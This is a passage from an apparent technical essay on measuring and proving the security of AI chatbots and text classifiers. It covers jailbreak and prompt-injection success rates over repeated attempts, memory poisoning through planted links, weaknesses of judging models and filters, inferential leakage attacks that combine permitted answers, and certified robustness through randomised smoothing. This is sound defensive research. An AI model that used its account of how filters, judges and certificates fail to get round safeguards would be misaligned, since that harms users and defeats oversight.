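If ε, the chance of failure per attempt, is one in a million, the chance of at least one failure in a million attempts is about 63%. A service that receives ten requests a second receives a million in about 28 hours. In a year it receives about 315 million, so an average of one failure a year requires an ε of about 3 × 10⁻⁹. The chance of at least one failure in the year is then still about 63%. Lowering that chance to 1% requires an ε of about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. These figures treat every request as an attack. If only one request in a thousand is an attack, ε can be a thousand times larger.

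Measured success rates often grow more slowly than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that the security company Gray Swan found a single strong prompt injection succeeded against this older Anthropic model 4.7% of the time. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, it would have reached 38% and 99%.

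The likely reason is that some requests are much easier targets than others. If one request in twenty always worked and the rest never did, the average success rate would be 5% after one attempt and still 5% after a thousand. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore models the success probability as varying from request to request. In this statistical model, the share of requests for which every attempt has failed shrinks in proportion to N^(−α) when the number of attempts N is large, where α depends on the attack, the language model and the method of judging success. Feng, Liu and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000 attempts, with an average error of less than two percentage points.

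For Opus 4.5, the share that resisted fell from 66.4% after ten attempts to 37% after 100. If it fell by the same factor again, attackers would succeed 79% of the time within 1,000 attempts. Newer models do much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts in a Gray Swan test, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. But an average doesn't limit the success rate for the request an attacker most wants fulfilled, which may be one of the easy ones.

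### When earlier answers help

Suppose a chatbot holds a secret six-digit voucher code and tells customers whether a guess is too high or too low. An attacker who has to write down 20 guesses in advance has a 20 in a million chance of guessing the code. An attacker who chooses each guess after seeing the last answer can halve the range every time and is certain to find the code within 20 guesses. Both attackers are allowed the same number of guesses, and each has a one in a million chance of being right on the first.

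There is nevertheless a simple bound that can hold against adaptive attackers. Suppose that on every attempt, whatever the attacker sends and whatever has happened before, the chance of success is at most ε. The first success has to come on some particular attempt, and for each attempt the chance that it comes there is at most ε. The total chance over q attempts is therefore at most

qε

The attempts don't have to be independent. The voucher game breaks the condition because the chatbot's answers narrow down the code, and by the twentieth guess the chance of success can be close to 1. If the chatbot said only "wrong" after each failed guess, the attacker could predict that reply and could just as well write down all 20 guesses in advance, so the bound of 20 in a million would hold again.

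For a chatbot, the condition requires an ε that covers the worst possible prompt. Yin and colleagues define the attacker's success as the highest probability that any prompt can achieve, where the only randomness is in how the model picks its tokens. If someone proved that this number is at most ε, and the system handled each request independently of earlier ones, qε would bound the success probability of even an attacker who studies every answer. But Yin and colleagues measured success on sets of known attacks, where their defence cut the average rate from 23.7% to 3.3%. The average over some prompts can't exceed the maximum over all prompts, so such a measurement can give a lower bound on the maximum but not the upper bound that a guarantee needs.

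The system must also carry nothing over from one attempt to the next, unless the proof allows for it. Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 attempts by 31 companies to use links to plant instructions in the memory of people's AI assistants. In its hypothetical example, a finance chief clicks a "Summarize with AI" button on a blog post, and weeks later the assistant strongly recommends a particular supplier. A bound that assumes the assistant's memory is empty would not cover that recommendation.

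A deterministic system always gives the same answer to the same prompt, so each prompt either always works or never works, and the highest success probability over all prompts is either zero or one. If a shop states an ε of 1% for a deterministic filter, the 1% can only refer to how somebody picked the prompts. An attacker who finds one prompt that works can keep using it and share it with others until the shop changes the system.

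If a system picks tokens at random, an attacker can succeed by repeating a prompt that has failed. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2, an older open model, 100 times each, using the default randomness setting of Ollama, a program for running models. The same requests had produced no successes against this model in their main benchmark. After 100 repetitions, the language model that judged the answers had counted a success for half of the requests, although some of the answers were incoherent or off topic. Making the model deterministic would stop repetition from working, but this may be hard in practice, since Feng and colleagues describe real-world language model inference as inherently non-deterministic.

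### The attacker's chances and the tester's confidence

Anthropic tested Opus 5 as a browser agent, a model that operates a web browser for its user, and no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder. If the scenarios were a random sample of the attacks that the model will face, we could be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 2.3%, because at any higher rate, 129 failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time.

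The 2.3% limits the attacker's chance of success on each attempt, so an attacker who tries repeatedly can have a higher chance of succeeding at least once. The 5% is the risk that the test produced a wrong limit. That risk doesn't grow with the number of attacks, but if the limit is wrong, it is wrong for every later attempt.

The risk of being misled grows if the tester runs many tests and reports the best one. Suppose a shop tests 20 versions of a chatbot, and each version has a true attack success rate of 2.3%. The chance that at least one version withstands 129 attacks without a failure is 64%, and the shop may then advertise that version as the secure one.

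Some statistical methods also give false certainty when there are no successes. The bootstrap, for example, estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed results. If those are all failures, every new sample is too, and the estimated range runs from zero to zero. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a paper on repeated jailbreak attempts, points out this problem in its own results and gives an exact upper limit of 3.6% instead. This limit is for 100 trials without a success and uses a slightly stricter convention than the one behind the 2.3%.

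Tests can't establish an ε nearly as small as a busy service needs. To show with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 3 × 10⁻⁹, a tester would have to run about a billion random attacks and see none succeed. At ten attacks a second, this would take about three years, and the result would apply only to the system as it was during the test.

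## What counts as a successful attack?

Every attack success rate depends on what the tester counts as a success. Suppose somebody asks the furniture shop's chatbot how to break into a stranger's car, and it replies, "Sure! Get the right tools, then work on the lock until it opens." A test that searches for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" would count this reply as a success, while a person judging whether it would help a thief would count it as a failure because it is too vague. If the reply instead began with "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" but went on to give complete instructions, the phrase test would count it as a failure and the person would count it as a success.

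In the template, the success condition is the bad event B. A guarantee for one choice of B can be worthless for another.

### Refusal phrases, judging models and people

If a successful attack means getting an answer without a refusal phrase, a guarantee is easy to get. The shop's software can put "I'm sorry" in front of every answer. Then no attack can succeed and ε is zero, but the rest of the answer can be as harmful as before. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2025) uses a phrase list only as a quick first check and keeps the answers the list flags, because models often refuse at first and then comply.

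Xu and colleagues follow a common practice and define success through a judge, a function that takes the answer and the original harmful request and returns "true" if the answer fulfils the request's intent. The judge is often another language model. A shop could run such a judge as an output filter and block everything it flags. The rate of successes according to that judge would then be zero for every attacker, again with a one-line proof. But a judge in a test knows the original request, whereas a filter sees only the message that the attacker chose to send. The judge can also be wrong:

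Pr[harmful answer] ≤ Pr[judge flags the answer] + Pr[answer is harmful and judge misses it]

The filter makes the first term zero for answers that reach the customer. An attacker will try to increase the second term, which the proof doesn't limit. Although flagging too much makes the chatbot less useful, the judge undermines the guarantee when it misses harmful answers.

Judging models produce both false positives and false negatives. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) compares four of them with two human raters. The main one, Llama-Guard-3-8B, agreed with the raters' consensus on 94.8% of 97 answers. In all five disagreements, it counted the attack as a success when both raters considered the answer safe. ShieldGemma-9B, the strictest of the other three about what counts as a success, missed ten answers that the raters considered compliant.

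In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), the automated graders' main error was missing successful attacks. One person labelled 618 answers without seeing the automated verdicts. The sample was deliberately difficult, with 341 answers on which the grader's five judgments had split, 197 on which it had abstained, and only 80 on which it had been unanimous. The person counted 494 successful attacks and the graders counted 402, with 342 attacks on both lists. The graders thus missed 31% of the successes the person found. They agreed with the person no more often than chance would predict on the split answers, and on only 63 of the 80 unanimous ones. Ordinary answers would probably produce fewer disagreements, and a second person might have disagreed with the first.

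Some disagreements between judges arise because they define success differently. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) notes such differences among six widely used judges. They may, for example, differ in how they treat correctness. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes earlier research in which models fooled safety classifiers with deceptive answers that sounded harmful. A judge fooled in this way would count a convincing but false recipe as a successful attack, even though the attacker gained nothing from it.

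People who grade answers against a written rubric can judge whether an answer is specific, correct and usable, which is closer to what the shop cares about. But nobody can write their verdicts into a proof as a formula, and the predicate φ has the same problem.

### The jailbreak oracle problem

A model that picks tokens at random can produce an enormous number of answers to one prompt, and some harmful ones may be possible but extremely unlikely. Lin and colleagues therefore ask whether a harmful answer is likely enough to matter. In their jailbreak oracle problem, the model, the prompt p, the judge J and the rule for picking tokens are all fixed. The question is whether there is an answer r, n tokens long, such that

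Pr[r | p] ≥ τ(n) and J(p, r) = 1

The threshold τ(n) is a chosen fraction, by default 1/10,000, of the average probability of the first n tokens of an answer. It has to decrease as n grows because each additional token makes an exact text less likely.

A proof that no such r exists would limit the probability of each harmful wording, but not their total probability. Suppose a chatbot can phrase a harmful answer in 1,000 ways, each with a probability of 0.05%. With a threshold of 0.1%, the answer to the oracle question is no, although half of all replies are harmful. Comparing with an average helps less than it may seem to, because a few very likely answers can raise the average far above the probability of most ordinary answers. Lin and colleagues say their default corresponds to jailbreaks that may appear once in 10,000 generations, but their definition doesn't imply that rate.

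Lin and colleagues also built a search program, BOA, and ran it for up to ten minutes on each of 128 harmful prompts. On Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, it found a harmful answer for 31 prompts (24%), compared with 12% for random sampling that processed as many tokens. If the judge is right, each answer found proves that the model can respond harmfully to that prompt. Most of the failed searches are weak evidence that no harmful answer exists, because 89 ran out of time and only eight finished. The researchers caution that even a finished search doesn't guarantee that there is none.

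The results also depended heavily on how the software picks tokens. When it always chose from a fixed number of the most likely tokens, BOA found harmful answers for more than 90% of the prompts. The problem fixes both the prompt and this setting, so even a perfect oracle would cover only an attacker who sends that one prompt.

### One jailbreak for all the questions

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) uses a much more demanding success condition. It describes filters that the company trained on artificial examples of allowed and forbidden content. Anthropic invited outsiders to attack a prototype and gave them ten forbidden questions. To win up to $15,000, a participant had to find a "universal" jailbreak, a single approach that produced detailed answers to all ten. In two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and nobody succeeded.

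A public demonstration in February 2025 used an updated system and eight questions. In it, 339 participants got past the first question, four got past all eight, and Anthropic decided that one of these four had a universal jailbreak. The number of successful attackers was therefore 339, 4 or 1, depending on the definition of success.

An automated grader compared the answers with those of a model without safeguards and decided whether they shared enough detail. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% on one question. Anthropic found that rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of submissions, but this doesn't measure how often a person would have disagreed with the grader.

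The rule makes sense for an attacker who needs many correct answers, for instance to build a chemical weapon, but is a poor fit for one who needs a single answer. A proof that no universal jailbreak exists would only show that every approach fails on at least one question. For example, an approach that has a 90% chance of getting a correct answer to each of ten questions, independently, gets all ten only about 35% of the time.

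A proof would also need a definition of "one approach". Xu and colleagues describe a jailbreak as a function that turns each harmful request into a prompt. But a list of ten unrelated prompts, one for each question, also fits that description, so the word "universal" adds nothing unless the definition limits how much the prompts may differ. Anthropic relied on judgement, calling one participant's jailbreak borderline partly because the jailbreak needed substantial changes for some of the questions.

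Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that testers found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak in the next version of the filters, over 1,700 hours of attacks and 198,000 attempts. The impressive rate of one in 198,000 is an average over only the attacks that the testers happened to try.

### Harm that no single answer contains

All of these conditions apply either to single answers or to sets in which every answer is forbidden. *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2025) argues that an attacker may not need any forbidden answer. The paper distinguishes a security adversary from an inferential adversary. A security adversary wants the model to produce an output from a forbidden set, and either succeeds or fails. An inferential adversary wants to learn the answer to a forbidden question and can combine the model's answers to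 permitted ones.

They measure the second attacker's success by how much the conversation changes the attacker's beliefs. Let q be the forbidden question, a* its correct answer and h everything the attacker has learned from the model. The impermissible information leakage is

leakage = p(a* | h, q) × log [ p(a* | h, q) / p(a* | q) ]

The fraction compares the attacker's belief in the correct answer before and after the conversation. Without the factor in front, a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% would count as much as a rise from 10% to 90%. If several answers are forbidden knowledge, the formula adds up their terms.

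Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) tested this with multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge, chosen so that safety filters would flag them if asked directly. A small model attacked a larger, filtered model by questioning it. In the first version of the experiments, one such attacker, which combined permitted answers, achieved an average leakage of 0.95 on biology questions, compared with 0.43 for a standard jailbreak method. The filters also flagged the combining attacker less often, 0.34 times per attack compared with 1.15. On chemistry questions, its lead was too small to rule out chance. Experts had not considered the test questions themselves dangerous, so the experiment shows that information gets past the filters, but not how much harm it could do.

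The corresponding guarantee, information censorship, requires that the expected leakage stay at or below ε for every choice of k prompts and every attacker whose initial beliefs belong to a stated collection. Here ε is an amount of information, not a probability. Because it limits only the average leakage, a system could meet the guarantee by revealing everything to a few attackers and nothing to the rest.

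### A burglar and eight storage rooms

Suppose the furniture shop keeps its most valuable rugs in one of eight storage rooms. The chatbot refuses to say which, but it will tell customers whether the rugs are upstairs, whether their room is heated and whether a van can park next to it. A burglar who knows the building can rule out half of the remaining rooms with each answer. With logarithms to base 2, which give the leakage in bits, the burglar's progress looks like this:

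| Answers received | Belief in the right room | Total leakage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/8 | 0 bits |
| 1 | 1/4 | 0.25 bits |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| 3 | 1 | 3 bits |

No answer names the room, so a filter that looks for the room number would find nothing to block.

Glukhov and colleagues give a theorem about how leakage adds up. If each answer on its own leaks at most ε, then k answers leak at most

kε + D

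where D measures how the answers depend on one another. They write that D is zero if all the answers follow from a single true value, as they do here. The theorem then gives a limit of 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 bits, but the burglar gets 3 bits. The bound fails because the formula multiplies by the final belief, so ruling out half the rooms counts for more when few rooms are left. Ordinary mutual information, which also counts changes in belief about the wrong rooms, does add up in this case: each answer provides one bit and all three provide three. The shop could also extend the guarantee to burglars who already know one or two of the answers. The worst single answer then leaks 1 bit, and the limit of 3 bits is correct.

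Glukhov and colleagues also describe a simple mechanism that satisfies the requirement for single answers. The chatbot gives its real answer with probability t and otherwise returns an empty one, where

t = ε / (largest possible leakage from one answer)

or 1 if the fraction is larger than that. To limit the leakage to 0.05 bits per answer, the shop needs t = 0.05/0.25 = 20%. If empty answers are worthless, honest customers receive exactly 20% of the usefulness they would otherwise have had.

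A burglar can repeat questions, and after asking each one 20 times has a 97% chance of knowing all three answers. If the shop wants to keep the total below 0.15 bits over these 60 questions, the additive rule allows 0.0025 bits per question, so t falls to 1%. Honest customers would then get an answer once in a hundred attempts, and the burglar's expected leakage would still be 0.19 bits. For a real chatbot, the shop would also have to find the largest possible leakage over all prompts and all the attackers it wants to cover.

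This mechanism is crude, but a second theorem applies to every mechanism that meets the requirement. For a customer who also wants information, it says in essence that

customer's gain ≤ ε + H + W

H is how uncertain somebody who knew the answer to the forbidden question would still be about the answer to the customer's question. W is how much the chatbot's reply strengthens the attacker's belief in answers that aren't forbidden, such as the wrong rooms. The bound uses whichever forbidden question and attacker make H + W smallest. The reasoning is that whatever a customer learns is either information about the forbidden answer or something the forbidden answer leaves open.

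A customer who asks about delivery prices is hardly affected, because knowing where the rugs are doesn't reveal the price. A customer who asks where to collect a rug they have bought has the same question as the burglar, so H is zero. Unless the chatbot points people towards the wrong rooms, this customer can learn no more than ε either. A shop can get around the theorem only by telling this customer apart from the burglar, for example by asking for an order number.

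### Gain compared with what?

The leakage formula subtracts what the attacker already believed, which seems right in principle. A chatbot that repeats the first paragraph of an encyclopedia article may violate its developer's rules, but it gives the attacker little that a library wouldn't. However, the baseline for a chatbot depends on the attacker's alternatives, which have to be determined empirically and change over time, whereas the rules of the encryption game fix its baseline at ½.

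In their experiments, Glukhov and colleagues used what a small model could answer alone as the baseline. An attacker with a search engine might have started from a higher baseline and gained less. Anthropic's grader instead compared answers with what an unguarded model would have said, so it could count an answer as harmful even if the same details were in a textbook.

An attacker's gain also depends on how well the model works during the attack. Anthropic found that some jailbreaks reduced a model's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, from 74% to as low as 32%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The drop varied between jailbreaks, and Anthropic expects attackers can find others that preserve more of the model's abilities.

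Companies have started to grade jailbreaks by such considerations. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale with four criteria: how much capability a jailbreak provides, how broad that capability is, how easily someone can turn the jailbreak into a weapon and how easily others can discover it. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a similar rating system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares it to CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, instead estimates the cost of a reliable jailbreak. Two of the four models FAR.AI tested, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the testing.

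A severity score helps a company decide which jailbreak to fix first, but a proof that no attacker gains more than some amount would need a mathematical description of what each attacker knows, which other tools they have and what they can do with an answer. The guarantee would have to cover both an expert who may need only one missing detail and a beginner who may be unable to use even complete instructions.

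The choice of baseline can also make the test too lenient. If two chatbots reveal the same dangerous fact, each developer can truthfully say that its chatbot adds nothing to what the other provides. Both chatbots would pass a test of added harm, even though attackers would be worse off if both refused. A guarantee could avoid this by fixing the baseline in H, for instance as the contents of a particular library on a particular date, without any chatbots.

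## How can a classifier be proved stable under small edits to a text?

A changed label is a convenient bad event for proofs because anyone can check whether it has happened, whereas deciding whether an answer is harmful takes judgement. Suppose the furniture shop uses a classifier to sort product reviews into "spam" and "genuine". The classifier catches a spammer's review, so the spammer swaps a few words and tries again. A certificate might guarantee that the label stays "spam" whichever five words the spammer replaces, and whatever replaces them. The certified radius is then five.

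The certificate works even if the shop sees only the edited review. If the shop certifies a radius of five around the text it received, every text within five edits has the same label. That includes the spammer's original if the spammer made at most five edits, so the edits did not change the label. The label may still be wrong, since the certificate only shows that it is stable.

### Images and random noise

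Most certificates of this kind adapt a method for images. An image is a list of numbers, one for each colour at each pixel, and the usual distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. All images within distance r of an image x form a norm ball. A certificate for a classifier f states that

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r

No computer could check every image in the ball. Randomised smoothing avoids this by replacing the classifier with a vote. The software makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to every number in each copy, classifies the copies and returns the most common label. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets this label. Two similar images produce almost the same noisy copies, so p can't differ much between them. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter worked out how much it can differ when the noise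 follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, derive the same result from a more general method. After an attacker moves the image by a distance d, the probability is still at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The label can't change while the lower bound on its probability is above ½, so the certified radius is σ × Φ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.95, the radius is 0.82. If the numbers run from 0 to 1, an attacker limited to this radius could change one of them by 0.82, or every number in a 224 by 224 pixel colour image by about 0.002. The formula works for any classifier because p is the only information about the classifier it needs.

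### From pixels to words

Neither the noise nor the distance works for text. Adding 0.3 to the word "sofa" doesn't produce another word. The distance is defined only for inputs of equal length and treats slightly misaligned sequences as far apart, as Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) point out in *RS-Del*. For example, "the sofa arrived with a broken leg" and "hello the sofa arrived with a broken" differ in all seven positions, although the only changes are a word added at the front and one dropped at the end.

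The first smoothing methods for text gave each word a list of synonyms and assumed that the attacker could choose only from those lists. SAFER (Mao Ye, Chengyue Gong and Qiang Liu, 2020) replaces words with random synonyms and takes a vote among the classifier's predictions. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023) argue in *Text-CRS* that such methods have relatively low certified accuracy because they treat all synonyms as equally likely. Certified accuracy is the share of texts that a classifier both labels correctly and certifies. The guarantee also doesn't apply if the attacker uses a word that isn't on the lists.

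Later methods allow any word as a substitute and measure an attack by the number of substitutions. The broadest measure is the Levenshtein distance, which also counts insertions and deletions. The two sentences about the sofa are two edits apart by this measure. An edit can change a word, a character or a byte, depending on the method, and a radius of five words allows far more change than a radius of five characters.

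### The masking certificate

For substitutions, the software can add noise by making many copies of a review and, in each copy, independently replacing each word with a mask symbol with probability β. The classifier labels each copy, and the most common label is the result. The probability that a copy gets the label "spam" is p.

Suppose the spammer replaces d words. With probability β^d, the masks in a copy cover all d of those positions. Such a copy looks the same whether it comes from the original review or the edited one, because the two reviews differ nowhere else. The proof takes three steps:

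1. For the original review, copies that show at least one of the d positions have a total probability of 1 − β^d, so they contribute at most 1 − β^d to p.
2. Copies that hide all d positions must therefore contribute at least p − (1 − β^d).
3. These copies contribute exactly the same amount for the edited review, so its score is at least

p − (1 − β^d)

Suppose the shop labels a review "spam" when the score is at least 0.5. With β = 0.9 and p = 0.95, the score after five substitutions is at least 0.95 − (1 − 0.59) = 0.54. After six, the bound falls to 0.48, so the method certifies five substitutions.

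With β = 0.1 and the same p = 0.95, a single substitution lowers the bound to 0.95 − 0.9 = 0.05, so the method cannot certify even one. A perfect score of p = 1 would raise the bound only to 0.1, which is still too low. The replaced word stays visible in 90% of the copies, and the bound covers the worst case, in which the classifier gets all of those copies wrong. Masking has to hide at least half of the words to certify one substitution.

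Chen and colleagues prove that this bound is the best possible when only p is known. For example, a classifier might flag a review whenever its input includes any of the words the spammer is about to replace. The replacement would then eliminate all of those votes. Proving a larger radius would require knowing something about how the classifier works.

The software could replace words with random other words instead of masks. Chen and colleagues show that, for the same β and p, the certified radius is at least as large as with masks, but that any advantage disappears as the vocabulary grows.

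### What hiding 90% of the words costs

A typical item in AG-News, a collection of short news texts, has 38 words, so hiding 90% of them leaves about four. In *CERT-ED*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) measured how well a classifier works with so few words. They trained RoBERTa, a fairly small language model, on texts with missing words. They compared RanMASK, an existing method that masks a fixed share of the words, with their own method, CERT-ED, which deletes words at random. The radii for RanMASK count only substitutions, while those for CERT-ED count insertions, deletions and substitutions.

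| Dataset and task | Average words | Accuracy without noise | 90% masked: accuracy, median radius | 90% deleted: accuracy, median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News, topic | 38 | 94.8% | 92.4%, 4 | 91.7%, 3 |
| IMDB, positive or negative film review | 231 | 93.5% | 86.9%, 2 | 88.3%, 2 |
| SpamAssassin, spam | 228 | 98.0% | 97.7%, 6 | 97.8%, 6 |
| LUN, unreliable news | 270 | 99.2% | 97.9%, 6 | 98.3%, 6 |
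| SatNews, satirical news | 385 | 94.2% | 92.1%, 4 | 93.2%, 5 |

Masking 90% of the words lowers accuracy by only 0.4 to 6.6 percentage points. The drop is largest for film reviews, probably because a single "not" can reverse a verdict. With 95% masking, accuracy on film reviews falls to 50%, which is no better than chance.

Chen and colleagues explain why some texts can still be classified correctly after masking and others can't. Suppose only K words indicate that a review is spam, and the classifier labels it "genuine" whenever all K are hidden. Then p is at most 1 − β^K. With β = 0.9 and two such words, that is 19%, so the classifier will usually miss the spam even without an attack. To reach the p of 0.95 in the worked case, the evidence must be spread over at least 29 words. The method therefore suits long texts in which many words point to the correct label.

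### Inserted and deleted words

A single inserted word voids a certificate that covers only substitutions. Text-CRS was an early attempt to cover insertions and deletions as well. It treats a text as a fixed number of slots, each holding an embedding, the list of numbers by which a network represents a word. Empty slots at the end hold padding. Zhang and colleagues describe every edit as a combination of moving words between slots and changing embeddings, and they use a different kind of noise for each operation:

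- For substitutions, the software picks random synonyms and prefers those closest in meaning.
- For reordering, it shuffles the words.
- For insertions, it adds bell-curve noise to the embeddings.
- For deletions, it blanks out random words.

They tested two types of network on AG-News, IMDB and Amazon reviews, and report an average certified accuracy of 81.7%.

Huang and colleagues worked out how many word edits these certificates cover. Deleting the first of n words moves each of the other n − 1 words up one slot and moves the blank n − 1 slots to the end, a total movement of 2(n − 1). The Text-CRS certificate for deletions can cover a total movement of at most n. For a text that fills 40 slots, deleting the first word causes a movement of 78, but the limit is 40. Huang and colleagues conclude that the certified edit distance is zero for any text longer than two words. This assumes that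 the text fills all its slots. A text that fills less than half of them might still get a certificate for one deletion. Either way, the 81.7% is not comparable with accuracy figures for word edits.

The method in *RS-Del* is simpler. The software deletes each word with probability β and takes a vote on what remains. It may seem odd that random deletions protect against insertions, but suppose the spammer inserts one word. With probability β, the software deletes that word again, and the rest is a random selection from the original review, just as if nobody had edited it. The edited review therefore scores at least βp. The same reasoning covers the other edits:

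- After d insertions, the score is at least β^d × p.
- If the spammer deletes d words, the original review is the edited one plus d words. The share of votes for "genuine" can then rise from 1 − p to at most (1 − p)/β^d.
- If the spammer substitutes d words, the software removes all d of them with probability β^d. The two reviews then look alike, and the bound is the same as for masking.

With β = 0.9, p = 0.95 and a threshold of 0.5, the radius is six if the spammer can only insert, 21 if they can only delete and five if they can only substitute. If the spammer can mix all three, the radius is five, because substitutions do the most damage per edit.

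Huang and colleagues tested RS-Del on malware detection, where attackers have good reason to edit files. They report a certified accuracy of 91% at a radius of 128 bytes for a detector called MalConv. The certificate needs about 1,000 calls to the detector, while trying every possible edit would take more than 10³⁰⁸ calls. With a threshold of 0.5, a radius of 128 requires a deletion rate of about 99.5%. That leaves about 5,000 bytes of a one-megabyte program, which is apparently enough to recognise malware.

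### How far the radius can grow

*CERT-ED* extends random deletion to classifiers with more than two labels. Its certified radius depends on the deletion rate β and on the gap between the two highest vote shares, p₁ and p₂. It is the largest whole number r with

β^r ≥ 1 − (p₁ − p₂)/2

Even if every vote agrees, the right-hand side is ½, so the deletion rate alone sets a maximum:

| Deletion rate | Largest possible radius | SpamAssassin: accuracy, median radius | AG-News: accuracy, median radius |
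|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 98.2%, 0 | 94.8%, 0 |
| 80% | 3 | 97.8%, 3 | 93.3%, 2 |
| 90% | 6 | 97.8%, 6 | 91.7%, 3 |
| 95% | 13 | 97.8%, 10 | 87.8%, 3 |
| 99% | 68 | 84.2%, 25 | 25.1%, 0 |

At a deletion rate of 50%, certifying one edit would require a vote share of exactly 1, which no sample can establish. At 80% and 90%, the median SpamAssassin email already has the maximum certifiable radius, so a better classifier wouldn't increase it. At 99%, AG-News items keep less than half a word on average, and the classifier does no better than guessing among the four topics.

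Long texts can clearly tolerate more deletion than short ones. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, therefore let the rate rise with the number of words n:

deletion rate = max(β₀, 1 − k/n)

AdaptDel sets k so that a text of average length gets the minimum deletion rate β₀. If β₀ is 90% and the average length is 270 words, k is 27. The deletion rate is then 95% for a text of 540 words and 99% for one of 2,700 words, so about 27 words remain in each case. A second version, AdaptDel+, tunes the rate separately for each range of lengths.

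This complicates the proof, because an attacker who inserts words also changes the deletion rate. The software has to check every combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions that totals one edit, then two, and so on, until it finds one that might change the label.

On Yelp reviews, SpamAssassin, IMDB and LUN, the two versions had mean certified radii more than 50% larger on average than those of RanMASK and CERT-ED, and lost at most two percentage points of accuracy. Huang and colleagues also report that the median number of texts covered by a certificate rose by up to 30 orders of magnitude. That corresponds to only about five more edits, because each additional edit in the CERT-ED results multiplies the number of covered texts by more than a million.

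Real attacks may change more words than these certificates cover, but smoothing seems to help against those attacks too. On AG-News, the unprotected classifier was correct on 22% of the texts under TextFooler, an attack that swaps words for synonyms, while CERT-ED was correct on 56%. These are test results rather than guarantees, and they count any attack that ran for more than ten minutes as unsuccessful. Chen and colleagues warn that randomness can hinder an attacker's search even when a successful edit exists.

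### Certificates for the network itself

A smoothing certificate applies to the vote, so the shop has to use the vote for its decisions. The network whose individual predictions are the votes may still change its label after one edit. Other methods certify the original network itself, with no sampling and no chance of error.

The older of these methods is interval bound propagation. Suppose one unit of a network computes 2a − 3b, where a lies between 1 and 2 and b between 0 and 1, so the result must lie between −1 and 4. The software repeats this calculation layer by layer, starting from the range of inputs that the attacker can produce. If the lowest possible score for "spam" is above the highest possible score for "genuine", no allowed edit can change the label.

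*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) explains why this method works poorly for text. The intervals need inputs of a fixed length, which excludes insertions and deletions. If the attacker may replace any one word with any other, the interval at every position must also cover the whole vocabulary. Together the intervals then contain every text of that length, and no useful classifier gives all of those the same label. Researchers have therefore mostly used the method for replacements from short lists of synonyms.

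Their own method, LipsLev, limits how fast the scores can change. Let g be the gap between the score of the predicted label and the next highest score, and suppose that no single edit can change this gap by more than G. Then k edits can change it by at most kG, and the certified radius is

g / G, rounded down

If the gap is 2.5 and G is 1, no two edits can change the label. To find G, the researchers work out the most that each layer can magnify a change and multiply these factors. Between layers, the text is represented as a sequence of vectors, so they use a version of edit distance that also applies to such sequences. They also train the network to keep G at 1.

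LipsLev needs only one run of the network and is at least 10,000 times faster than earlier methods for the same kind of classifier. Its results are much weaker, however. On AG-News, it certified the correct label for 38.8% of texts against one edit and 13.9% against two. Each edit changes a single character, and replacing one word can take several edits, so the certificates are even weaker than a comparison of the radii suggests. The results are probably weak partly because multiplying the worst cases of all layers gives a very cautious G, since no real text may trigger all of them at once. The method also covers only convolutional networks, which slide small filters along the text, and current language models are transformers.

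Smoothing works with any network, but its certificates are only probably correct. A text of 38 words has 2³⁸ masked versions, or about 275 billion, so nobody computes p exactly. Instead, the software draws a sample and calculates a lower limit for p. If all 4,000 votes in a sample agree, p is above 99.9% with 95% confidence. The remaining 5% applies to each text separately, so if the shop certifies 1,000 reviews this way, up to 50 of them on average could have a radius that is too large. The random choices also have to be unpredictable, as they did for the filter that reads nine sentences out of ten.

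### The cost in model calls

Huang and colleagues called their classifier 5,000 times per text, 1,000 times to choose the label and 4,000 to certify the radius. With CERT-ED, this took 2.4 to 5.8 seconds per text on an A100 GPU. RanMASK took 4.0 to 17.8 seconds because its masked copies are as long as the original, whereas CERT-ED shortens its copies by deleting text. Chen and colleagues used a million calls per prompt to certify safety filters.

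Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, propose a cheaper substitute, which they call a proxy certificate. It works as follows:

1. The shop collects a few hundred reviews like those it expects to receive and runs the full certificate on each. It doesn't need to know the correct labels.
2. The software makes one noisy copy of each review and records how confident the classifier is in its label.
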